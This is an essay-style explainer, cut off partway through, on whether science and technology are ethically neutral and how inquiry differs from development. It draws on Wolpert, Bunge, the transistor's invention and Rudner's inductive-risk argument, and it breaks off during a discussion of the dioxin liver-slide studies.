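# Is developing technology ethically neutral, and how does it differ from seeking scientific knowledge?

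## What does it mean to call science or technology ethically neutral?

To call science or technology ethically neutral is to claim that it is neither good nor bad in itself, and that moral questions begin with the person who applies a discovery or uses a tool. Scientists and engineers have often made this claim, and many philosophers of technology reject it. The dispute affects how far the people who discover or build something are responsible for its consequences. In one of the best-known statements of the claim, Lewis Wolpert (1929–2021), a developmental biologist at University College London, accepted neutrality for science but denied it for technology.

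In *The Medawar Lecture 1998 Is science dangerous?*, Wolpert (2005) held that reliable scientific knowledge is value-free, that science is not the same as technology, and that scientists are not responsible for the technological applications of their work. He defended this view for at least twelve years, for quite different kinds of reasons.

In the simplest sense, science is ethically neutral because facts about the world are neither good nor bad. Wolpert (1998), in a newspaper column titled *Ethics don't come into it*, pointed out that this is true of the fact that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, and he thought the same of any genes that might predispose people to violence. In his view, people have to accept such facts and, if necessary, do something about them. Technology differs, he argued, because it aims to make things, while science aims to understand them. He supported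 this distinction by arguing that science had almost no effect on technology until the late eighteenth century, and that even the steam engine, the bicycle and the first aeroplane owed nothing to it.

Wolpert's argument about scientists' responsibility rests partly on how hard it is to predict where research will lead. In a 2002 statement for the Nobel Prize website, he described how biologists in the 1960s took nuclei from the cells of developing and adult frogs and put them into eggs whose own nuclei they had removed. They wanted to know whether genes disappear or switch off for good as an embryo grows. Some of the eggs developed, which showed that the genes still worked. The resulting frog was a clone, but cloning was incidental to the experiment. Wolpert thought the history of science was full of such cases, in which researchers could not know what they would find, let alone what others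 would make of it. He also argued on political grounds that industry, government and other funders control how science is applied, and that no group of experts should settle moral questions on the public's behalf.

Wolpert held that scientists still have the duties of any citizen, to be honest and do no harm, and a special duty to make public their work and its possible applications so that a democracy can decide. According to The Irish Times' *Scientist warns against placing curbs on research*, a report of a lecture in Dublin, he also wanted them to indicate how reliable their findings are. The special duty is hard to reconcile with the argument from prediction. A scientist can publicise only the applications that she foresees, and she can hardly claim that those were unforeseeable. The argument still excuses the frog biologists, but a researcher who has described the likely uses of her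 results needs a different defence.

The distinction between science and its applications has also been convenient. During the Cold War, American scientists who spoke against some use of technology risked being accused of subversion, and the historical study *What is Basic Research?* describes the separation of natural science from practical application as a strategy of "relief" for individuals, the profession and its institutions. A convenient distinction can still be valid, but it matters what people have counted as science and what they have counted as application.

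### Four things that people call neutral

"Science" can mean a system of knowledge or a complex of human activities. Velázquez (2021), in *New Challenges for Ethics*, called the long debate over the neutrality of science "rather sterile" because the disputants failed to separate the two. She argued that only cognitive values may decide whether a theory stands, but that scientific activity has to answer to moral and political concerns as any other human activity does. Her view of scientific knowledge is a version of the value-free ideal, on which moral and political values play no part in judging whether the evidence supports a hypothesis.

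"Technology" similarly has two meanings. In *Introduction to Ethics of Science and Technology*, Olivé contrasted the common picture of technology as a stock of artefacts with one of people acting on purpose, with aims, beliefs and values. In his simplest example, someone who wants to open a coconut polishes a stone into a knife. The knife is an artefact, which is something made on purpose to serve a function, and software is one too. Polishing the stone is part of development, which covers designing, making and releasing a technology but not using it.

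Four things might be called neutral: a body of knowledge, the inquiry that produces it, an artefact, and the development that produces the artefact. Each has to be judged separately. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) describes a case from 1971. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that grows in the human gut. Pollack, then an instructor on a training course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, feared that the experiment might cause cancer in people. Whatever it revealed about viral DNA in a bacterium would have been, in Wolpert's terms, just the way the world is, and that knowledge could be neutral. The inquiry was still open to moral objection because carrying it out might have made people ill. The debate that followed helped lead to the 1975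 Asilomar conference on the safety of such research.

Wolpert did not object to judgements of this sort. In Dublin he remarked that the scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep went through 277 trials before they succeeded, and he called the idea of similar trials on humans "monstrous". This is consistent with his claim in a 2010 interview, Web of Stories' *Is science dangerous?*, that scientific knowledge has "zero ethics", because in Dublin he was judging an experiment rather than knowledge.

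They do show, though, that his contrast between science and technology is lopsided, because it compares a product of science, knowledge, with the activity of technology, making things. A fair comparison would set knowledge against artefacts and inquiry against development, and it is far from obvious that science is neutral in both. The French biologist Jacques Monod, in a passage that appears in *The ‘ethic of knowledge’ and responsible science*, agreed with Wolpert that true knowledge is "ignorant of values". Yet he thought that the activity of seeking it begins with an ethical choice, the decision to make objectivity the condition of knowledge, since nobody could have derived that decision from objective knowledge beforehand.

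### Three meanings of "neutral"

Like "science" and "technology," "neutral" has several meanings. A person who calls something neutral may mean that it has no moral properties, that it serves good and bad ends equally well, or that its users are fully responsible for the results. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

Philosophers have argued most about moral properties. According to the value-neutrality thesis, artefacts contain no values and only their uses are good or bad. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) states the thesis in its strong form, as the claim that technological artefacts necessarily do not embody moral values. Because this claim covers every possible artefact, a critic can accept that many actual tools embody no moral values and still refute it with one possible artefact that does.

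The hammer is the usual example of equal suitability. Heyndels quotes a remark attributed to Noam Chomsky that a person can use a hammer to build a house or to crush a skull, and a similar remark by the mathematician Hannah Fry that GPS began with nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. Both examples are fair, but they don't show that every technology is neutral. Woodruff, in *Neutrality in Science and Technology*, argued that claims of this kind need checking artefact by artefact. A carpenter's hammer can drive nails to hang a picture or to build a gallows. Bombers and bulletproof vests have a narrow range of uses, since a bomber drops bombs to damage people and things, and a vest helps its wearer survive a shooting.

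A tool that serves good and bad ends alike might be neutral because it carries no values or because its values cancel out, just as a ball may lie still because nothing pushes it or because two pushes cancel out. In an extract published by OEB Insights, the philosopher Luciano Floridi used this distinction to deny that any technology is ever simply "at rest". He argued that people always design technology for some users and some uses rather than others, and that even the choice between chopsticks and forks brings some values with it. Someone could accept all this and still say that the values cancel out. Heyndels counts this as a weaker version of the neutrality thesis, and he doubts that anybody could make sense of the arithmetic it requires, let alone show that the values always sum to zero.

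The claim about responsibility is the one that affects people's working lives. According to an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the value-neutrality thesis "gives great succour to inventors and engineers", because it seems to absolve them of the ill effects of what they create. But showing that a thing is neutral does not show that its maker is innocent. That requires a further argument about the maker. Even if a kitchen knife has no moral properties, a shopkeeper does wrong by selling one to a customer who has just said he plans to commit murder. Nor does a lack of values make a thing equally suited to good and bad uses. Nobody designed the smallpox virus, so it embodies nobody's aims, yet it is much better suited to killing people than to helping them.

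An act can be morally permissible, or even good, without being neutral. It is neutral if it contains nothing to assess morally, and permissible if it passes moral assessment. Developing a vaccine, for example, is open to moral judgement and is usually judged very favourably. In *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* (2023), Floridi called the design of any technology "a moral act" and judged properly designed digital technologies to be a force for good. He also allowed that a designer may face several equally good trade-offs, so moral assessment need not single out one correct design.

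Wolpert relied on the same distinction when he discussed the atom bomb. He asked whether Western scientists should have refused to work on it, and asked readers to imagine that Germany had then built one and won the war. He was arguing that the work was justified, which he would not have needed to do if the work were neutral.

### When a person is responsible

If the nature of a thing does not determine who is responsible for it, other conditions must, and moral philosophers largely agree on what they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three that most analyses share. The person's action must be causally connected to the outcome, which normally means she had some control over events. She must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences, and she must have been free to act differently. Rudy-Hiller (2022), in *The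 Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, reports that philosophers usually reduce these to two, control and knowledge, which are each necessary and together sufficient.

Each condition raises a difficulty. Causal contribution is hard to trace when many people have a part in the result, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and a weak response to accident reports. They concluded that it was hard to blame any single person, because each failing alone might not have been fatal.

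Foresight raises the question of how much a person needs to have known. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* asks whether a person must be aware that her conduct is wrong to be blameworthy, or whether the capacity for that awareness could be enough. What counts as foreseeable also changes as people learn. The Stanford entry describes a programmer who, when computer worms were new, released a self-copying program onto the internet as an experiment, and it spread much faster than he had expected. He may have had an excuse, but a programmer who did the same today would not, because everyone in the field now knows what worms do.

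Intention is not a separate item among the three conditions, but it affects how serious a wrong is. Aiming at a harm is ordinarily worse than merely risking it. Still, a lack of bad intent is not a full defence. If it were, nobody could be guilty of negligence, and the makers of the Therac-25 could not be blamed for the harm it caused.

Wolpert's defence of scientists conflates two claims, that knowledge is value-free and that scientists lack foresight and control. Only the second, which he supports with his points about prediction and about who holds the money, can show that a scientist is not to blame. It is a good excuse when true, but it does not depend on knowledge being value-free. If researchers could predict exactly what others would do with a finding, they would lose the excuse even though the finding would still be value-free. Likewise, an engineer who could not have foreseen a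 harm has the excuse even if her artefact is full of values.

Responsibility covers who was at fault and who should make amends, but also what people ought to do from now on. It may be impossible to say who was to blame for the Therac-25 overdoses, but it could still be quite easy to say that the next manufacturer must test its software and investigate every report of an overdose. Wolpert's duty to publicise applications also concerns future conduct, so a scientist can owe it without having done anything wrong.

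### The three main positions

People generally give one of three answers to whether science and technology are neutral. The most permissive is that both are. According to Olivé, its defenders hold that pure science and pure technology contain only epistemic values, such as truth and coherence, and that ethical problems arise only when someone applies the knowledge or uses the technology for wrong ends. Wolpert holds that only science is neutral.

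The remaining answer is that neither science nor technology is neutral. Wolpert wrote his 2002 statement against one advocate of this view, Sir Joseph Rotblat, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Rotblat strongly opposed the idea that science is neutral and that scientists bear no blame for its misapplication. He wanted scientists to take an oath, modelled on the Hippocratic one, that included a promise to consider the ethical implications of their work "before I take action". Olivé gives a reason for the same view. If science and technology are systems of people acting on purpose, then anyone can evaluate those people's intentions, ends, means and results, including results they did not want.

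Part of the disagreement comes from the ambiguities above. Defenders of neutrality tend to talk about products and their critics about activities, so both may be right about what they are describing. But Wolpert and Rotblat did disagree about conduct. Rotblat thought scientists must weigh the likely uses of their work before they do it, while Wolpert thought they need only tell the public what those uses might be and leave the weighing to others.

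## How does developing a technology differ from seeking knowledge?

Wolpert's contrast between understanding things and making them is best described as a contrast between inquiry and development. Philosophers have proposed that the two differ in their aims, their products, how they succeed or fail, and what people do when their ideas do not match the world.

### Aim, product, test and direction of fit

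Scientific inquiry aims at truth, while developing a technology aims at making something that works. An essay in The New Atlantis describes this, as "a rough approximation", as the difference between explanation and production. Inquiry produces claims that are true or false, such as the claim that a virus causes a certain disease. Development produces artefacts, such as a vaccine against that disease, which may be effective, safe or cheap but not true or false. Engineers also make many claims, for instance that a bridge will carry forty tonnes, but they make them in order to build the bridge.

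Scientists judge a claim by the evidence for it, while people judge an artefact by how it performs. An artefact can perform well even if the science around it is wrong or unsettled. As the essay points out, electric lights work whether or not there is an ether, the medium that physicists once thought light travelled through.

The difference is clearest when something goes wrong. Suppose a physicist predicts that a metal will expand under certain conditions, and a careful experiment shows that it shrinks. The experiment refutes her hypothesis, but her inquiry succeeds because she has learnt something about the metal. Karl Popper thought that science advances this way, by guesses and refutations. His former student Miller (2007) held in *Putting Science to Work*, a lecture to engineers, that the main function of experience in science is to eliminate mistakes. A collapsed bridge, by contrast,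 is a failure of engineering, even if its designers learn a lot from the wreckage.

Engineers sometimes break things on purpose to test a claim, as when an engineer loads a trial beam until it snaps to find out how strong it is. For the moment she is conducting an inquiry, and the break is a result rather than the disaster it would be in a finished bridge.

Philosophers call the remaining difference "direction of fit". Beliefs are like maps, and designs are like plans. If a map shows a bridge where there is none, the mapmaker should correct the map, but if the plan for a new road shows one, the builders should build it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon drew a similar contrast in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) between scientists, who are concerned with how things are, and engineers,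 who are concerned with how things ought to be.

Simon's "ought" need not be moral. The encyclopedia gives the general form of a technical rule as "If one wants to achieve X, one should do Y", and a poisoner can follow such a rule as well as a doctor can. Engineers impose plans on the world, but they also adapt those plans to it. They turn a customer's wishes into a list of things the device must do, and turn that list into specifications for its parts. Then they build and test prototypes, and often have to revise the specifications or even the list. They revise a plan to get one they can carry out, whereas a scientist who revises a belief has finished once the belief is right.

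Miller gave a logical reason why knowing how the world works is not enough to change it as one would like. A typical scientific law has the form "if A happens, C follows", so someone who knows the law and knows that A has happened can deduce C. An engineer starts with C, the result she wants, and needs to find some A that she can bring about. She cannot deduce A from C, so she has to guess an A and use the law to check whether it would produce C.

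The law of the pendulum is an exception, because we can use it to calculate the length needed for a chosen period as well as the period for a given length. Nobody can calculate a recipe for beer from the laws of chemistry in this way. The period of a simple pendulum, the time it takes to swing out and back, is t = 2π√(l/g), where l is its length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. It follows that l = gt²/4π², so a pendulum with a period of two seconds must be about one metre long.

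Miller concluded that science helps engineers only by ruling out designs that will not work. The discovery that viruses cause the common cold, for example, suggests that antibiotics will not cure it but does not supply a cure. He probably went too far, since a good theory also improves an engineer's guesses, and he himself allowed that science can provide "happy suggestions". But an engineer still has to turn a suggestion into a design, and Miller's argument explains why even a complete theory of a subject could leave all the inventing to do.

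### From Aristotle to Agazzi

The distinction goes back to two Greek words, *episteme*, usually translated as "science" or "knowledge", and *techne*, usually translated as "craft" or "art". Agazzi (1998) argued in *From Technique to Technology* that both words implied knowing the reasons for things, so *techne* meant more than manual skill. *Episteme* concerned the truth of what people know, and *techne* the efficiency of what they do. Plato often used the words interchangeably. In his dialogue *Ion*, Socrates denies that a performer of poetry has a *techne* because he cannot explain what he does.

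Aristotle also distinguished natural things from artefacts. A natural thing has the source of its growth and movement within itself, while an artefact comes from its maker's aims. He observed that a buried wooden bed may sprout, but it will grow wood, not another bed. So nobody can say what an artefact is without mentioning what somebody wanted.

According to The New Atlantis essay, Francis Bacon (1561–1626) chiefly wanted science to provide knowledge of underlying causes, which would then give people the power to invent, rather than particular inventions. He therefore kept a distinction between science and technology, though he can seem to abolish it when he asks people to judge natural philosophy "by its fruits" and writes that human knowledge and human power "do really meet in one". His method did more to blur the distinction. He thought that investigators should force nature out of its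 usual state by experiment, so they would have to make things in order to find things out. Since then, the fact that people are building things has not been enough to show that they are developing technology rather than seeking knowledge.

Mario Bunge, an Argentine-born physicist and philosopher, gave the most systematic modern account in *Technology as Applied Science* (Bunge, 1966), whose title states its thesis. Radder (2019), in *Science, Technology, and the Science-Technology Relationship*, explains that for Bunge the same methods and theories could serve two purposes. Using them only to learn is pure science, such as the study of cells, while using them mainly for practical ends is applied science, such as cancer research. Scientists look for true laws, and technologists turn those laws into rules for effective action.

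Bunge held that a true law can justify a practical rule but that the success of a rule can never justify a law. He gave the example of telescope makers, who rely heavily on geometrical optics, which treats light as travelling in straight lines. Bunge knew that this theory is false, yet the telescopes work. They also depend on skills such as lens grinding that owe little to any theory. So a working telescope does not show that the theory behind it is true.

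Hevia Martínez, in *Can we apply the science/technology distinction to the Social Sciences?*, reports that Bunge later formally represented a science as a list of ten components and a technology as a list of eleven, with values as the extra component. Bunge divided these values into internal and external ones, and thought that the external ones, which technologists adopt from an employer or client, had no counterpart in basic science. This is partly why he considered basic scientists innocent but thought technologists could be guilty.

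The formal comparison is less decisive than it looks. Hevia Martínez notes that other philosophers find values in science too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many engineers set their own tasks and want to change the world for their own reasons. Bunge's eleventh component is still useful if it means, more narrowly, that people must mention a purpose a device serves to say whether it is a good one, but need not mention any purpose to say whether a hypothesis is true.

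Agazzi described the same contrast as one between a cognitive attitude, which seeks objective knowledge, and a pragmatic attitude, which seeks concrete results. He noticed that people often used it to free science from moral responsibility. He thought science was plausibly separate from mere technique, meaning practical skill that works without anyone needing to know why. But he accepted only a conceptual distinction between science and modern technology, because in practice neither can now exist without the other.

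### Objections

Bunge's phrase "applied science" has not held up well. People built water wheels, mechanical clocks and eyeglasses long before modern science existed, and Wolpert used similar examples to show that technology did not depend on science. A chemist of the time described Henry Cort, who invented an important process for making wrought iron in the eighteenth century, as "a plain Englishman without Science". Sometimes the scientific explanation comes later and makes little difference. One of Miller's examples is a 1956 stress analysis of the strapless evening gown, which dressmakers had successfully produced many years earlier.

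Bunge could answer by definition, since he counted Roman engineering and medieval agriculture as crafts and reserved "technology" for work that uses scientific theories or methods. As Radder observes, this makes his account immune to historical counterexamples. But the definition is too narrow for ethics, because a person who makes gunpowder is responsible for much the same things whether or not she understands the chemistry. In any case, the examples do not count against a difference between inquiry and development, because if Cort could make good iron without being able to explain it, making and explaining are different achievements.

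Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer, raised a subtler difficulty in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). He identified six kinds of knowledge that engineers use in design:

- fundamental design concepts, such as how a device works and what shape it normally takes
- criteria and specifications
- theoretical tools
- quantitative data
- practical considerations
- "design instrumentalities", or ways of going about a design

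According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only the theoretical tools and the data match what Bunge meant by applying scientific theories to the objects of technology. Engineers produce much of even this knowledge themselves, because scientists have had no reason to study how a particular component behaves in very specific conditions. Developing a technology therefore involves a great deal of seeking knowledge, but it differs from science in that engineers can stop when they know enough to make the thing work.

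Scientists often behave like engineers. Radder argues that design and construction pervade experimental science, and that scientists rely on rules of thumb and convenient approximations, just as technologists do. He cites a study of laser physics that found at least six models of one phenomenon, the natural broadening of spectral lines. The physicists did not treat these models as rivals, because each served its own purpose. He concludes that the differences between science and technology are generally a matter of degree.

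This is a strong argument that we can't tell the two apart by watching people work, but a weaker one about whether their standards differ. A physicist may use a model she knows is false because it is good enough for one experiment, but she would be wrong to call it true because it is convenient. Radder himself finds a difference in what each field needs to repeat. Once physicists can produce a laser beam in a ruby crystal and get the same result by other means, they no longer need the ruby and can study lasers in general. A manufacturer needs the whole process to work repeatedly, often for years and in places much less orderly than a laboratory, which is why a vaccine that succeeds in a test tube may still fail in patients.

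The political scientist Donald Stokes objected to separating basic from applied research. His book *Pasteur's Quadrant* is named after Louis Pasteur, who wanted both to understand microbes and to stop them from spoiling wine and causing disease. Stokes argued that one project can have plenty of both the desire to understand and the desire to be useful, so the two are not opposite ends of a scale. He was right, but his objection depends on the distinction between the two aims. If wanting to understand microbes were the same as wanting to get rid of them, it would not be remarkable that Pasteur wanted both.

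Bruno Latour went further in *Science in Action* (1987), where he used the word "technoscience" and refused to distinguish between a scientific fact and a technical object. In a passage that Radder quotes, he argued that people who build facts and people who build objects have the same problem of convincing others, controlling their behaviour, gathering resources, and getting the claim or the object to spread. This is often an accurate description of how laboratories operate. But it concerns how claims and machines win acceptance, which is a different matter from whether the claims are true or the machines work, since a false claim can be widely believed.

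News coverage also makes science and technology seem like one thing. Bunge (2012), in *Technoscience?*, complained that the science sections of most newspapers report on engineering and medicine. The boundary really is hard to find in some fields, such as genetic engineering and perhaps machine learning, but it is much easier to find in cosmology or the design of air conditioning.

### The transistor

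The invention of the transistor at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1947 is a good test of the distinction because its developers wanted both an explanation and a device. Bell Labs belonged to the American telephone company AT&T, which needed amplifiers to strengthen weak signals. William Shockley, a physicist there, proposed making one from a semiconductor, a material such as germanium that conducts electricity less well than a metal. He wanted to use an electric field to change how well the semiconductor conducted. As his colleague Bardeen (1956) recalled in a Nobel lecture, Shockley calculated that this "field effect" should be large enough to amplify a signal.

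According to Physics Today (1997), the group pursued the field effect because it seemed most likely to lead to a useful device. That was a development decision. Several researchers then looked for the effect, but none found it. Their tests didn't bring the group closer to an amplifier, but they were good experiments because they revealed that the group had misunderstood something about semiconductors.

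John Bardeen tried to work out why the electric field wasn't getting inside the material. He suggested that charges trapped in what he called "surface states" were blocking it, and he calculated that quite a small number of them would be enough. This was inquiry, because the hypothesis would be a success if it was true, whether or not anybody found a way round the obstacle.

The next step is harder to classify. Bardeen and the experimental physicist Walter Brattain set out to study the surface states. On 17 November 1947, Brattain followed a suggestion from the chemist Robert Gibney and immersed a semiconductor in an electrolyte, a liquid that conducts electricity (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997). This neutralised the blocking effect. The finding was evidence about surface states and also removed the obstacle to Shockley's amplifier. Shockley called it "electrifying" because the group had at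 last overcome the obstacle.

A month later, on 16 December, Bardeen and Brattain achieved amplification with two metal contacts on a piece of germanium, using a principle nobody had planned to use. One contact released "holes" (places where an electron is missing, which behave like positive charges) into the germanium. The other contact collected them, and a small signal at the first produced a larger one at the second.

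In *A History of the Invention of the Transistor*, Brinkman, Haggan and Troutman (1997) called the transistor "truly a discovery not an invention", because Bardeen and Brattain were investigating surface states and ways to reduce them. Bardeen also said that the principle came out of basic research on surfaces, but he added that Shockley's unsuccessful proposal had helped to direct the research towards surfaces. Brattain was well aware that they were making something valuable. Laws (2022), in *The Surface State Job*, quotes his recollection that he told his carpool that month that he and Bardeen had produced an amplifier, and swore them to secrecy the next night.

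The work on the germanium transistor both developed a technology and sought knowledge, but its two results can be separated. One was a device that amplified signals, and the other was a claim about how holes carry current in germanium. Physicists could go on to ask whether the holes travelled along the surface or through the interior, and a wrong answer would not have stopped the device from working.

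The group's later conduct was also mixed. Bray (1997), who had worked on semiconductors at Purdue University, writes that secrecy over patent applications delayed the Bell Labs publication by six months, and that the group worried about competition from Purdue. The delay suggests that the group wanted more than to be first with a discovery, but it would have had less reason to worry about Purdue's physicists if it had cared only about patents.

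Later steps are easier to classify. The first transistor was delicate, and Shockley designed another, the junction transistor, which needed special crystals that Gordon Teal produced. *American Physicists William B. Shockley, Walter H. Brattain, and John Bardeen* dates its first successful test to 12 April 1950 and describes it as more durable and much easier to manufacture. Durability and ease of manufacture are merits in a device, but they have no bearing on whether a theory of semiconductors is true. Even so, theory did more here than rule out bad designs, the role Miller's account would suggest for it. Huff (2000), in *John Bardeen and Transistor Physics*, places Shockley's crucial work on the junction transistor in the month after Christmas Eve 1947, more than two years before that test.

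The economist Richard Nelson used the transistor as a case study of basic research in industry. The Roots of Progress summarizes his paper in *Shuttling between science and invention* and concludes that neither research nor researchers always fit neatly into "basic" and "applied". Narayanamurti, Odumosu and Vinsel (2013) go further in *The Discovery-Invention Cycle* and call the divide arbitrary. It often is arbitrary as a way of sorting people, institutions or projects. Bardeen, for example, explained the surface states and helped to build the amplifier as part of one project for a telephone company.

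But we can distinguish inquiry from development in a non-arbitrary way by asking what would have made each result a failure. Bardeen's explanation would have failed if the surface states did not exist, and the amplifier would have failed if it did not amplify. Inquiry and development therefore differ in their aims and standards, but a single afternoon's work can have both aims and be judged by both standards. A researcher who says she was only trying to find something out may be telling the truth about one of her aims, but she may also have been building something.

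## Is the search for knowledge itself free of ethical values?

If a hypothesis succeeds by being true, it seems that scientists should not use moral and political values to decide whether the evidence supports it. This reasoning motivates the value-free ideal. Because it is an ideal, its defenders can admit that scientists often fall short of it. They only need to show that scientists can come close and should try.

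### The case for the ideal

Early in the twentieth century, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that science and ethics cannot conflict because they address different questions. He thought people get their goals from ethics and learn from science how to reach them. For example, engineers can work out that a dam would flood a valley and light a city, and still not know whether they should build it.

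The German sociologist Max Weber made a similar point to students in Munich near the end of the First World War. Stapleford writes in *Science as a Vocation* that the students wanted their professors to tell them how to live, and that Weber refused because a scholar was not "a prophet or a savior". In Weber's view, a scientist could show them what would follow from a course of action, including "inconvenient facts" about their convictions, but could not show them whether to want the result. According to Velázquez, Weber wanted to protect the objectivity of the social sciences from investigators' personal values. He also thought that investigators should not use their results to promote those values.

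The ideal rests both on the claim that facts do not settle what to do and on the claim that wishes are not evidence. A researcher who hopes a vaccine is safe has no more reason to believe it is safe than a colleague who hopes it is dangerous. The philosopher Carl Hempel, quoted in Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), wrote that value judgements lack "all logical relevance" to a hypothesis, meaning that they can neither support it nor count against it.

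There is also a political reason to keep moral values out of scientific findings. Betz (2013) argued in *In defence of the value free ideal* that if experts' moral views shape the findings a government acts on, a handful of experts will be setting goals that democratic institutions should set. A similar problem arises in private decisions. A patient choosing between two treatments wants to apply her own values to the facts, and she can't if her doctor has already mixed his into them.

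Science can still have moral content, and Weber thought it did. He accepted that scientists cannot prove scientifically that science is worth doing, but he called it a "moral achievement" to face inconvenient facts and try to make one's convictions coherent. His position resembles Monod's view that inquiry begins with an ethical choice. Values can motivate people to look for the truth without determining what is true.

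### Where values could enter

A scientist chooses a question and a method, judges the evidence and communicates the result, and moral values could influence each of these steps. Most defenders of the ideal of value-free science object only to their influence on how she judges the evidence.

Defenders of value-free science concede that ethical values influence the choice of question, since a government that funds research on malaria rather than baldness does so partly out of concern for the sick. They also concede that ethics limits the choice of method, so researchers may not infect people without their consent, however much they would learn. Ethics applies to communication too. A scientist has a duty to be honest, and she may face a hard moral choice about whether to publish instructions for making a dangerous virus. The defenders can concede all this without giving up their view, because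 compassion may lead someone to test a malaria drug but has no effect on whether the drug works.

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner agreed with defenders of value-free science that the usual arguments against them were weak, calling them "utterly too frail". These arguments were that people must value science in order to have it, that they must choose which problems to study, and that every scientist is a "mass of predilections". The defenders could reply that people decide to have a science, and pick a problem, before the scientific reasoning starts, and that scientists should try to keep their predilections out of it. Rudner wanted to show that scientists need values within the reasoning itself, when they judge the evidence.

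### Rudner's argument from the cost of error

Rudner started from the premise that scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

Rudner compared a drug with a batch of belt buckles. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. We would accept much weaker evidence that a batch of machine-stamped buckles is not defective. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously framed the problem that way.

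Hempel later called the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". To calculate its effect, suppose that the hypothesis that a chemical is harmful has probability p given the evidence. Let C1 be the loss from a false alarm, in which toxicologists accept the hypothesis although the chemical is harmless. Let C2 be the loss from a missed hazard, in which they reject it although the chemical is harmful. For simplicity, suppose that correct verdicts cause no loss.

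If the toxicologists accept the hypothesis, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C1. If they reject it, they are wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is pC2. Accepting is better when

(1 − p)C1 < pC2,

which we can rearrange as

p > C1/(C1 + C2).

This applies the general rule of choosing the act with the better expected result, which Jeffrey (1956) called the Bayes criterion in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If a missed hazard is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5.

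Toxicologists who agree that the evidence gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.3 can still disagree about whether to accept it. Those who assign a loss of 9 to a missed hazard and 1 to a false alarm should accept that the chemical is harmful, because accepting has an expected loss of 0.7 and rejecting has one of 2.7. Those who assign a loss of 1 to both errors should reject the hypothesis, because accepting still has an expected loss of 0.7 but rejecting has one of only 0.3.

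The same calculation applies in reverse to Rudner's drug example. The hypothesis is that the drug is safe, so wrongly accepting it is worse than wrongly rejecting it. If it is nine times worse, chemists need a probability above 0.9 before they accept the hypothesis.

The consequences of being wrong determine how much evidence is enough, but they do not change the probability of 0.3. If a toxicologist raised that probability because missing a hazard would be terrible, she would be treating her fear as evidence, and Hempel's objection would apply to her.

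The example also shows that "accept" can mean either believing a claim or acting as if it were true. A chemical with a 0.3 probability of being harmful is probably harmless, so toxicologists who accept at that probability that it is harmful presumably don't believe it. They are recommending that people treat it as harmful, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance without believing that her house will burn down. The threshold therefore governs action rather than belief, and a defender of the ideal may say that scientists, as scientists, should leave decisions about action to others.

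### Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey agreed that scientists must make value judgements if they accept hypotheses, and he concluded that they should not accept hypotheses. In his view, their job is to work out how probable a hypothesis is and report that probability.

His main reason was that one finding has many uses. Suppose scientists have tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and found no active virus. A doctor wants to know whether to inoculate a child, and a vet wants to know whether to inoculate a pet monkey. The evidence might be strong enough for the monkey and too weak for the child. If the scientists simply accept or reject the hypothesis that the batch is free of active virus, their decision will be wrong for one of the two. Using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it would be too strict for everybody with less at stake. But if the scientists report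 a probability, the doctor and the vet can each weigh it against the consequences of a mistake in their own case. The difficulty is worse for a law of nature, which people may use in many decisions with different stakes.

Rudner had answered this reply three years before Jeffrey published it. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability p is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is p. So if accepting hypotheses requires value judgements, reporting probabilities does too.

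Jeffrey responded that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. A person can be 30 per cent confident that it will rain without accepting any hypothesis about her own confidence, just as she can be six feet tall without having measured herself. But Jeffrey admitted that Rudner's objection was weighty and that his own view needed a satisfactory theory of probability, which did not exist. He also admitted that his view did not resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. He thought that these difficulties "may be fatal" to his proposal, but that they could not justify Rudner's premise that scientists accept hypotheses.

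A more practical difficulty is that a scientist who publishes a probability not only has a degree of confidence but also gives other people a number to rely on. To get that number, she has normally had to treat some data as sound and some method as reliable, and she could have been wrong about either.

### The dioxin slides

Heather Douglas argued that scientists run inductive risks throughout a study, when they choose a method, classify the data and interpret the results, as well as when they accept a conclusion. Policy makers cannot weigh most of these risks because they never hear about them.

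Her example was research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals that are widespread in the environment. In 1978, Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the first long-term study of whether dioxin causes cancer. They had given female rats one of three daily doses for two years, with about 50 rats at each dose and an undosed group for comparison. They then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. American regulators relied heavily on the study when deciding how much dioxin to allow.

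Pathologists have read these slides at least three times:

- Kociba's team published its own reading in 1978.
- Robert Squire read the slides again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency.
- Seven pathologists read them in 1990 for a private contractor, at the request of the paper industry.

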